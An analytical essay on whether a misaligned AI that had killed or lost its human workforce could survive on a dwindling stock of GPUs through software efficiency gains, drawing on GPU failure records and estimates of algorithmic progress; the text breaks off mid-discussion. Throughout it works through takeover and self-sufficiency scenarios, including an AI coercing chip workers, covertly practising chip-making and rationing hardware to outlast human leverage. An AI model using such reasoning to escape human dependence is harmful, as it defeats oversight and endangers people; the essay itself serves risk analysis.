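# Algorithmic efficiency gains as a way for misaligned AI to need fewer chips

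## Chip replacement as human leverage, and the efficiency reply

AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which fail after some years of use. Making new ones takes a long industrial chain that people run. Some writers on AI risk see this as a safeguard, because a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would still need people for its hardware even if they had lost every other means of controlling it. The influence this gives people is chip-replacement leverage. The efficiency reply is that better software would weaken this leverage by letting the AI keep its abilities on fewer and fewer chips.

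### The argument from chip failure

Jeffrey Heninger made the case for such leverage in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a blog post from the second quarter of 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. "TAI" means transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society. Heninger was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had described in 2022 how a superior AI might kill everyone on Earth at once. Heninger accepts that people could lose such a conflict but argues that the AI would not necessarily win it.

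An AI that killed the people who run its power supply and make its chips would destroy the system that keeps it running. Data centres draw on an electricity grid, and its power plants need people to operate them and to manufacture replacements for the many parts that break. The GPUs last about five to seven years, by Heninger's figure. Their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains there is, in which a few companies dominate each step and the steps are spread across the world. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

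Later accounts of the chip industry are consistent with this. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design AI chips, but most designers rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them, and output grows only as fast as the slowest step in the supply chain, as the research institute Epoch AI explains. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a handful of suppliers also control key inputs, including high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In a 2026 debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished while the machines and textbooks stayed. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI to learn such skills much sooner than Lee does, but she still guesses that today's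 AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

Heninger considers four objections. First, an AI might work out the whole supply chain, but it could not be confident of its skills without practice. Dexterous robot hands would not be enough, since most people have dexterous hands and still have to learn a trade. Second, the AI might practise beforehand, but people would have a fair chance of noticing, because a chip factory is easier to detect than a hidden goal. Third, it might coerce or persuade the skilled workers, though it would have to win over a large group scattered across the world. Fourth, it might not care whether it survives. Heninger grants that the argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but notes that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

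Human leverage also depends on how many chips the AI needs, which none of these exchanges covers. If an AI loses its chip supply, its stock of working chips shrinks through attrition, as chips fail and nobody replaces them. Some chips fail at random, and others wear out. Wear-out becomes more likely with age, so chips of the same age tend to fail around the same time. The AI is in trouble once the stock falls below what it needs, whether the chip workers are dead or refusing to help. If it comes to need fewer chips, this happens later.

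### One server or ten thousand GPUs per robot

A few months before Heninger wrote, Steven Byrnes asked in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) how much computing it would take to run artificial general intelligence (AGI) once people, or the AGI itself, had spent a few years making it more efficient. By AGI he means a system that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. One reason he asks is self-sufficiency, the ability of an AI to keep electricity, machines and chip production going without people. An AI that seeks power over the long term has a motive to release a pandemic or start a nuclear war only if it could keep operating afterwards.

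Byrnes imagines an Earth with no people, one AGI server, one solar cell and one robot body that the AGI controls remotely. The robot builds a second, cruder robot out of old car parts. The two find more parts and build two more, and the number keeps doubling until there are enough robots to start on harder tasks. Byrnes says this story "basically falls apart" if running N robots in real time takes a data centre with N × 10,000 high-end GPUs.

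In that case, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of GPUs they need. One robot needs 10,000, eight need 80,000, and a hundred need a million. Car parts are plentiful, but each new robot is useless without another data centre's worth of chips, the one component the AI cannot yet make. If a single server can direct a robot, the AI can keep adding robots for a long time using chips that people left behind. Byrnes notes that one AGI might direct several robots at once, with a simpler autopilot that handles routine movements and passes on only the difficult decisions. That would divide the number of GPUs by a constant, but the total would still grow in proportion to the number of robots. For example, if one AGI on 10,000 GPUs could manage ten robots, each additional robot would still need 1,000 GPUs on average.

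Byrnes thinks the case that favours the AI is the likely one. Based on a comparison with the human brain, he gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough. He leaves aside the separate dispute over whether anyone could improvise a chip industry from salvage. His argument bears on human leverage because it makes the AI's self-sufficiency depend partly on how many chips it needs, which software can change.

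Cotra describes the same mechanism in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. At first, she suggests, the AIs might multiply just by shrinking themselves to fit more copies on the same hardware. Once they exhausted the gains from software, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings and power stations to keep growing. Cotra is writing about growth, but a population that is losing chips could use the same savings to stay the same size.

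### Training, inference and the ways to need less

An AI model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, which are a very long list of numbers. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the speed of hardware in FLOP/s (operations per second).

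Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Suppose a model took 30,000 GPUs three months to train and one copy runs on 30. The table shows the capacity left as the chips fail, assuming the work divides evenly among the remaining GPUs. The third column adds a tenfold saving in inference hardware.

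| Working GPUs | Copies at 30 GPUs each | Copies at 3 GPUs each | Time to repeat the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 months |
| 3,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.5 years |
| 300 | 10 | 100 | 25 years |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 250 years |

An AI that has lost 99% of its chips can still run ten copies of itself, or a hundred with a tenfold efficiency gain. But it could not realistically train a successor by the old method, because training would take 25 years and the remaining GPUs would fail long before then.

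Such savings are gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of computation. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If a new training method needs one unit of computation to match what the old one achieved with four, the gain is four. Some gains are scale-dependent, meaning their size changes with the amount of computation used. A method might save a factor of ten in a giant data centre but almost nothing on a single server, so an AI would benefit less from that method as its stock of chips shrank.

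Three techniques matter most for running a model on less hardware. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Quantization stores and processes the model's numbers with fewer bits; going from sixteen bits to four cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the arithmetic, though all the parameters normally still have to be held in memory.

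### Three different numbers of chips

"How many chips does the AI need?" has at least three answers, and arguments about leverage often slide from one to another.

The smallest of these chip counts is the number needed to run one copy of the AI. The AI needs at least that many to survive, and Byrnes's picture of a lone server with a robot assumes only that many. Barnett writes that a frontier model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training can run on a cluster of only a few, and worries that governments therefore could not contain a dangerous model once somebody had trained it.

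A workforce, however, must do many tasks at once to keep a power grid running or rebuild a chip factory, so the hardware it needs depends on the number of tasks and the computation each one takes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies. (The table's thousand copies are counted differently, because one set of GPUs holding one set of weights can work on many tasks at once.) But the figure is not fixed, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* makes clear. If each task takes a hundred times more computation because the model reasons longer before it answers, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The same chips can also become able to handle more tasks. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a finding from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold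 in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of surviving chips is therefore a poor guide to the size of the workforce unless one also knows how much computation each worker needs.

Training or improving a model is usually the most demanding use of chips. An AI whose only goal is to persist might not need to do it, but one that has to learn chip-making, or is trying to distil itself into something smaller, needs extra hardware for training and experiments. How much extra is uncertain, and the gap between the computation needed for training and for running may not be permanent. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn into a competent engineer of twenty takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work, whereas Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, has suggested a comparable ratio of several hundred million for AI. Barnett also attributes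 the sharp division between training and running to current methods, and thinks that models able to do AI research could improve algorithms rapidly through inference alone.

### What the efficiency reply assumes

The reply is a chain of five premises:

1. The number of chips that a given ability requires falls quickly.
2. It falls for the abilities that matter to survival and rebuilding.
3. It can keep falling when no new chips arrive.
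4. It falls faster than chips fail.
5. The hardware that remains can do enough work to rebuild a supply of chips.

The number of chips needed for a given level of ability could fall quickly in general but slowly for the tasks that an AI would need to do to survive without humans. A distilled model might match its teacher on exam questions yet be unable to diagnose a strange fault in a lithography machine, and an AI without humans would face strange faults constantly. For the efficiency reply to work, chip needs have to fall for that kind of task as well.

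Continued efficiency gains without new chips are a separate assumption, because efficiency research itself uses computing power. A new method usually has to be tested many times, in many versions, before anyone knows that it works. An AI that could not replace its failing chips would have to run these tests on a shrinking supply of GPUs, and each GPU it used for testing would be unavailable for keeping itself running.

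The race between efficiency and attrition comes down to a short formula. Let C be the number of working chips at the start and k the number that one copy needs. If a share a of the chips fails each year, and the need per copy falls by a factor g each year, then after t years the AI can run

(C / k) × [g × (1 − a)]^t

copies. The workforce holds steady or grows as long as g is at least 1 / (1 − a). With 10% of chips failing each year, the need has to fall by a factor of about 1.11 a year; with half of them failing, by a factor of 2. Take the 30,000 GPUs from the example, a loss of 20% a year and a need that falls by a factor of 1.5. After five years about 9,800 GPUs are left, but each copy now needs only about four, so the AI runs nearly 2,500 copies where it began with 1,000. If the savings then stopped, the workforce would shrink by a fifth every year. Wear-out makes things harder for the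 AI, since a goes up as the chips age, and a pace of improvement that was ample in the second year may be too slow in the seventh.

Even if g is high, the AI will eventually run out of working chips unless it can rebuild its chip supply, because k cannot keep falling forever and the last chip will eventually fail. Rebuilding depends on the size of the workforce and on robots, power and materials, which software efficiency doesn't provide. If the AI cannot rebuild, efficiency gains only delay when it needs people again. That delay could still be very valuable to the AI, because it would have more years to acquire robots, learn the engineers' skills or find people willing to help.

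## Field records of how fast chips fail

How fast the AI has to improve its software depends on how fast its chips fail. Heninger put a GPU's lifespan at five to seven years, and other claims range from one year to more than eight. Most of the evidence comes from operators of supercomputers and AI data centres, who log faults because they interrupt work. Their logs cover tens of thousands of chips, but most span only a few months or years, and most count interruptions, which are far more common than permanent chip failures.

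### Seven years of the Titan supercomputer

The fullest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20 GPUs, ranked first among the world's supercomputers in November 2012 and ran until the summer of 2019, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation using survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research for estimating lifetimes when some subjects are still alive at the end of the study. A GPU that still worked when Titan closed, or when engineers removed it, counts as having lasted at least that long.

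In 2016 the GPUs started to fail in an unexpected way. The cause was silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor on the GPU's circuit board, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study. GPUs failed more often where the cooling air was already warm when it reached them and where the job scheduler kept them busier.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same data with one of the original researchers in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. Of the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016, 3,093 failed with an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 lost their connection to the host computer, or 22% in total. Over 100,000 GPU-years, that is roughly 4% a year, which is probably too low. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through a machine with 18,688 places, so engineers must have replaced thousands that had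 shown neither fault, and some of those would have failed later.

The yearly average also hides the fact that failures clustered at around 3.5 years of service. Min and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes whose shape parameter sets how the risk of failure changes with age. A shape of 1 means the risk stays the same as a chip ages, and a higher shape means it rises as the chip wears out. Their estimates correspond to a shape of about 5 for lost connections and about 7 for the main group of memory errors. With a shape of 5, the risk grows with the fourth power of age, so a four-year-old GPU is 16 times as likely to fail in the coming month as a two-year-old one.

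Other GPUs may not wear out this steeply. One corroding resistor caused many of the failures, and another board design might not have that weakness. Titan had also been running for about 3.5 years when the corrosion appeared, so the effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of other conditions in the building in 2016. Few of the GPUs that Oak Ridge installed after 2016 failed before Titan shut down. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), another analysis of Titan, leaves out the newer GPUs because they seem to have failed by a different process.

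The evidence for an effect of heat is stronger. Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air entering at the bottom. Min and colleagues estimate that GPUs in the bottom cage took nearly twice as long to lose their connection as those in the top cage. Location in the room also mattered. About 6% of all the older GPUs lost their connection, but in some cabinets over 15% did. *SSH-Net* (2026), which applies a neural network to the first failure of each GPU, gives the same ranking of the cages.

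### Records from AI clusters

Titan's chips were much weaker than the ones that run AI today and drew less power. The best-known record for newer chips comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that run, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. If each of those 220 faults had permanently destroyed one GPU, Meta would have lost 1.34% of the run's GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

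Many such faults are temporary, though. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster where GPUs accounted for 9 of 21 recorded faults, more than any other component, but restarting the server cleared most faults within minutes. The 9% is therefore closer to a rate of serious GPU faults than to a rate of permanent failure.

Meta's later experience also points to a lower figure. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Defects in the GPUs' processors and memory caused 31% of them. If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, that is a rate of about 3% per GPU per year, or 5% if one adds every fault in the devices on the server's internal data bus, a category that includes storage drives as well as GPUs. Faulty GPU processors had fallen from the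 leading cause of interruptions to the fourth, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixes for particular kinds of failure and to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly. They also traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to only seven servers, so counting interruptions would overstate the number of bad machines there by a factor of about five.

The overcount can be far worse than that. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of error logs from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 848 Nvidia A40 and A100 GPUs and, later, 320 H100s. The A40s and A100s logged 63,253 errors, or 75 per GPU. Well over half were memory errors of one type, and a single defective GPU produced 99% of those. The logs include 32 uncorrectable memory errors and 31 lost connections, the two faults that marked a dying GPU on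 Titan. Even if each of these had killed a different GPU, 63 of the 848 would have failed in 2.3 years, or about 3% a year. The H100s had far fewer errors, but they were new and ran at only 20% of capacity on average.

Roughly 3% to 9% of young, professionally maintained modern GPUs seem to fail each year. This rate may not hold for older GPUs. Meta's Llama record covers less than two months and Delta's less than two and a half years, and Titan's GPUs were older than that when their wave of failures came.

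### The claim of three years at most

People who doubt that the AI industry can last often cite a much shorter lifetime of one to three years for GPUs in heavy use. The software blogger Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to a Twitter post by an anonymous investor. The investor quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who thought that after a year or two of constant high use "the lifespan will be three years at most". The architect gave no failure rate. Goedecke thinks the quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, an arrangement that would reward them for sounding sure. The claim became more pessimistic as others repeated it, until three years was the lifetime "under optimal conditions".

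Goedecke counters this with several public statements about old chips. Google has said that some of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, are eight years old and still run at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Neither company said how many chips had failed, and Goedecke admits that Amazon might have been replacing failed A100s with unused ones from a backlog. Google's example shows that chips can last eight years, but not that they typically do.

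Titan's survival curves are better evidence. Goedecke reads them as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the coolest cages were still working after three years. After six years, the share was over 90% in the best positions and a little over 60% in the worst. A maximum lifespan of three years can't be right for those chips. It could still be right for some newer ones, which run hotter, and the Llama figures can't rule it out because a chip that wears out in its third year may work normally in its first. But the claim rests on one unnamed person's guess, so it deserves much less weight than the records.

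The architect may have been thinking of chips that are replaced before they fail. Operators often retire working chips because newer ones make better use of the same building and electricity. According to figures Goedecke cites, a B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A company short of electricity would therefore get two and a half times as much computing by replacing its A100s with B100s, even if all the A100s still worked. Oak Ridge likewise retired Titan while it could still run, preferring to put the money and effort into its successor, Summit.

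Much of the public dispute over depreciation (spreading a chip's cost over its expected years of use) is about this economic life. A firm that writes its GPUs off over three years is predicting prices and new products as well as how the hardware will hold up. Only the physical lifetime matters for chip-replacement leverage, because an AI that cannot get new chips has nothing to upgrade to and would keep its old ones until they broke. If electricity were scarce, it might switch off its least efficient chips, but it could keep them as spares.

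### Chips without a repair crew

All these records come from sites with working air conditioning, spare parts and people to fit them. Titan's engineers repaired its GPUs in three rounds, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Delta's staff waited for running jobs to finish, rebooted the faulty server and replaced a GPU if that did not help. One memory fault persisted there for 17 days because nobody was watching for it.

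Operators also keep spare hardware to cover failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that training a language model on 480 GPUs brought hardware trouble almost every week, and that four spare servers were kept for the 60 in use. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and found it would need 20% extra hardware if recovery from a failure took 40 minutes, but only 5% if it took five minutes.

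A misaligned AI could easily take over some of this work. Meta (2025) describes a routine of detecting faults, sorting them and restarting jobs on healthy machines, and Salpekar and colleagues report that software already finds and removes many faulty servers automatically. Software can also reboot a server, but replacing a fan or a leaking coolant hose, or moving a good GPU out of a dead machine, requires physical work.

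One broken part can disable a whole server. Suppose that 9% of GPUs fail each year, that a server holds eight, and that the server is useless once any of them has failed. Then 53% of servers would be lost in the first year, along with hundreds of GPUs that still work. On Delta, 35 errors in the links between GPUs affected all eight GPUs in a server at once. Salpekar and colleagues also list storage drives, network switches, cables and cooling systems among the causes of interruption. If its cooling pumps all failed, an AI could not use even its working GPUs.

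An AI with robots or human helpers would recover most of this loss through salvage. A server with one dead GPU still has seven good ones, and its power supply and memory can keep other servers running. Repairing individual parts on a GPU board might save more. Many of Titan's boards failed because of a resistor, which is far simpler to make or scavenge than a processor.

Lighter use would also help chips last longer. Titan's GPUs failed less often when they were cooler and less busy, so an AI could slow its chips down, spread them out or run them only in cold weather. This would reduce how much it could compute. No operator has run a large set of modern GPUs gently for ten years, so it is hard to say how much longer the chips would last.

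Running one copy of an AI on faulty hardware is easier than training one. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs must work at the same time, so a single failure stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to restart, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the affected group of GPUs, which raises this to 80%. At the same failure rate, a copy of an AI on 30 GPUs would be interrupted about every six weeks.

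### How long a stock of chips would last

A small calculation shows what these rates mean for the efficiency reply. It is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rates for an AI without human help. Let N be the number of chips at the start and m the number the AI needs with today's methods. Let E be the efficiency factor, so that the AI needs only m/E chips after its software improves. If the stock shrinks at a constant continuous rate r, then N × exp(−r × t) chips remain after t years. Setting this equal to m/E and solving for t gives the time until the AI has too few:

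t = ln(N × E / m) / r

If the AI starts with 100 times as many chips as it needs and loses 9% of them a year (r = 0.094), as in the pessimistic reading of the Llama record, the stock lasts ln(100) / 0.094, or about 49 years, without any gain in efficiency. If software becomes 100 times more efficient in that time, N × E / m rises to 10,000. This doubles the logarithm, so the stock lasts about 98 years. Every tenfold gain adds another 24 years. At the 3% loss rate that the newer records suggest, the starting stock would last about 150 years without efficiency gains.

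Those numbers would leave people with very little leverage, but they depend on old chips being as reliable as new ones. Suppose instead that the chips wear out and the share still working after t years is exp(−(t/8)^3), a Weibull curve with a shape of 3. This is milder wear-out than Min and colleagues found on Titan. Under this curve, 95% of the chips still work at three years and 66% at six, close to what Goedecke read off for the worst positions in Titan's coolest cages. The average chip lasts 7.1 years, near the top of Heninger's range.

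| Years without new chips | Share working, constant 9% yearly loss | Share working, wear-out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 62% | 78% |
| 8 | 47% | 37% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% |
| 13 | 29% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 24% | 0.1% |

For the first several years the AI is better off with chips that wear out. Then the stock collapses. The time until it runs short is now

t = 8 × [ln(N × E / m)]^(1/3)

which gives 13.3 years for the same hundredfold surplus. A 100-fold efficiency gain raises this to 16.8 years. The gain that bought 49 years in the first case buys three and a half here, because by year 13 the stock is losing about two thirds of its remaining chips every year.

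Part of the difference comes from the average lifetime, which is 10.6 years in the first case and 7.1 in the second. Stretching the wear-out curve until its average is also 10.6 years isolates the effect of its shape. The stock then lasts about 20 years, and the 100-fold gain adds five years. Two sets of chips with the same average life can therefore differ by a factor of more than two in how long they support the AI, and by a factor of nearly ten in how much time the AI gains from better software. Most field records provide only an average failure rate, which isn't enough to determine either quantity.

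On the original wear-out curve, the AI can at first keep its workforce steady with almost no improvement in software, but the number of chips needed per copy has to fall by a factor of 1.5 in the ninth year and nearly 3 in the fourteenth. Statistics on computing needs could show whether software has ever improved that fast, but whether it could do so while the AI's chips are failing is a separate question.

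Real stocks of chips would probably fall between the two cases, since they contain different models of different ages in different conditions. Even a small group of durable chips can make a stock last much longer. Suppose that 90% of the chips follow the wear-out curve and the other 10% never wear out but fail at random at 9% a year. The stock then lasts about 24 years, and a 100-fold efficiency gain adds the full 49 years. The Titan data give some support for a mixture like this, because Min and colleagues needed two separate lifetime distributions to describe the memory errors, and only one had the steep rise with age. How long the AI can hold out depends on how long the last 1% of its chips survive, and seven years of Titan data provide almost no evidence about that.

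All of these examples assume that a chip ages as quickly on a shelf as in a running server. If chips in storage didn't age at all, an AI with a hundredfold surplus could run 1% of them at a time and replace each one when it failed. With an average working life of 7.1 years, the stock would last for about 700 years, and the shape of the failure curve would hardly matter. Efficiency gains would also help much more, because halving the number of chips in use would double the time instead of adding a fixed number of years. In practice, circuit boards can corrode even when they are switched off, but a careful AI could probably still stretch its supply well beyond 13 years this way. However, 99% of its chips would be idle, so it would have only a hundredth of the computing power with which to rebuild the chip industry.

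## Statistics on how fast computing needs have fallen

Most published estimates of how fast computing needs have fallen are between 2.5× and 60× a year, which would make up for even chips wearing out quickly, for a time. But the highest estimates are for training rather than inference, and all of them come from years when developers' supply of chips was growing.

### How researchers infer efficiency from past models

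A newer model usually has both better methods and more computation behind it, so comparing it with an older one does not reveal how much the methods helped. Researchers try to separate the two by fitting an equation to many models at once. A simple version is

P = u × ln(F) + v × t + w

where P is a model's performance, F is the FLOP its training took and t is its release date in years. The number u measures how much extra computation helps, v measures how much a year of better methods helps, and w is a constant. If t goes up by one year and P stays the same, F can shrink by a factor of exp(v/u).

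For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that a model's score rises by 0.168 (u) for each unit increase in the natural log of computation and by 0.297 (v) for each year of better methods. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A year of better methods therefore raises the score as much as multiplying the computation by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9. A score that took 10^25 FLOP one year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP the next.

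### The estimate of 3× a year

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by how well a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. Its equation has separate terms for a model's parameters and its training text, and lets the efficiency with which models use each improve at its own rate. The paper compares about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicts the performance of models left out of the fit.

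In Ho and colleagues' preferred model, the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. The abstract of the paper's conference version gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year. "About 3× a year" is therefore a central estimate with wide uncertainty in both directions.

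An often-quoted 22,000-fold saving comes from the same work. It is an extrapolation of the yearly rate over 2014 to 2023, and Ho and colleagues never observed a saving of even 10,000× in their data. They note that early researchers are unlikely to have trained models with huge amounts of computation, so there may be nothing to compare the later models with. But they also say they have no compelling evidence that applying every modern method would let extremely small models match much larger ones. An AI that had lost 99% of its chips would be relying on being able to do something close to this.

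Progress was also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brought the same benefit as using about 7 times as much compute (with an interval of 3 to 46), or nearly two years of average progress. An AI whose chips would last ten more years could not count on another invention of that size in that time.

### From 6× to 60× a year

In the older data, methods improved as computation grew, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Rosetta Stone study therefore estimates u only within families of models that share methods and training data but differ in size. It also replaces next-word prediction with a single capability score, which Ho and colleagues calculated from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI).

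The central estimate is that the computation needed for training fell about 6× a year. It comes from only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, because no others had enough data. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The estimates depend on u, which measures how much extra computation improves performance. A lower u gives a higher rate of progress, because better methods must then account for more of the improvement. Estimating u from all the models instead of the three families lowers the rate to about 3×, but this probably understates the contribution of better methods, because the newer models were also larger.

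A simpler approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the training computation needed to reach it falls. The best-known example is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures performance by an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them and fits a line through them. A weighted average of the lines shows the computation needed falling 57× a year, and the median shows 16×. The paper gives a best guess of 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

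Outliers can badly distort this method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training computation. Ho and colleagues warn that a naive reading of this gap gives a rate of 5^12, or 244 million, a year, when Grok 4 had simply used far more computation than its performance required. Their own estimates using the direct method ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and they put them in an appendix as less reliable. In the MIRI analysis, the rate is 2× at one score level and nearly 30,000× at another. Leaving out two models known for heavy use of computation lowers the weighted average only from 57× to 44×, so those two models don't fully explain the high average.

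### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap arises because the 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newer estimates also include later stages, which can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores. Some of these gains shift computation from training to inference, because a reasoning model does better when it writes out long chains of thought before answering.

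A model that takes less computation to train can still cost more to use, as in a comparison that MIRI uses as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with about a tenth of the training computation and fewer than half the parameters. It cost more to use because the price per token (a fragment of text) was similar and its answers used many more tokens. An AI trying to do the same work on fewer GPUs might have gained much less than the tenfold drop in training computation suggests, or nothing.

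Estimates also depend heavily on which models are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a 50-fold fall in the training computation needed to pass a fixed, low benchmark score, but an 8,000-fold fall when the sample also includes small developers. Small developers often specialise in low-compute models, and one unusually efficient model is enough to set the record for least computation.

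The training compute reported for a distilled model leaves out the compute used for its larger teacher. The main Rosetta Stone estimate therefore excludes models known to be distilled, although developers often do not disclose distillation. Including them changes the estimate only slightly, to 5×. The MIRI analysis includes distilled models on the grounds that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. This is the better choice for assessing the efficiency reply, because an AI that is losing chips is itself a large model and could serve as the teacher while it still has the hardware to run.

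The higher estimates are closer to the AI's situation in one respect, since it only needs to match its own existing abilities. But they are the least precise, and they measure the computing needed to train a model rather than the number of chips needed to run one.

### The falling price of inference

Evidence about inference is more useful for judging how far efficiency gains can replace chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collects the prices that companies charged for running models between April 2024 and late 2025. It calculates the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, which accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but use many tokens. It then fits price against score and date, much as the studies of training fitted performance against computation and date.

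The lowest price at which a model reached a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. But prices can fall for reasons that would not help an AI with a fixed stock of chips, such as companies accepting smaller profits when a competitor appears or buying newer chips that do more work per dollar.

To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many firms can offer the same one, and its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers then divided the remaining price decline by the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3× a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

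*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the separate contributions of hardware and algorithms to falling prices on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hardware became about 1.3× cheaper a year, and the remaining 3.22× a year is attributed to algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. Together these imply that the open-weight price fell about 4.2× a year. The split assumes that hosts of open models earn steady, thin profits. If their margins were shrinking, some of the 3.22× came from competition instead of better algorithms.

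This result is close to the 2024 estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, notes how well the two agree with each other and with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and converts the three figures to halving times of 8, 7½ and 6 months. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 2024 estimate is about training models to predict text over eleven years, this result is about the price of answering exam questions over a year and a half, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

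### Capability density

How much memory a model's weights take up depends on its number of parameters, so a smaller model with the same abilities can run on fewer chips. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this kind of progress with what they call capability density:

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12/4 = 3.

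To find the effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve relating a model's size to how well it predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions, and a second relating those predictions to benchmark scores. They then used both curves in reverse to convert the scores of 29 open models into equivalent sizes, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

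The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months from February 2023, or grew about 12-fold a year. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

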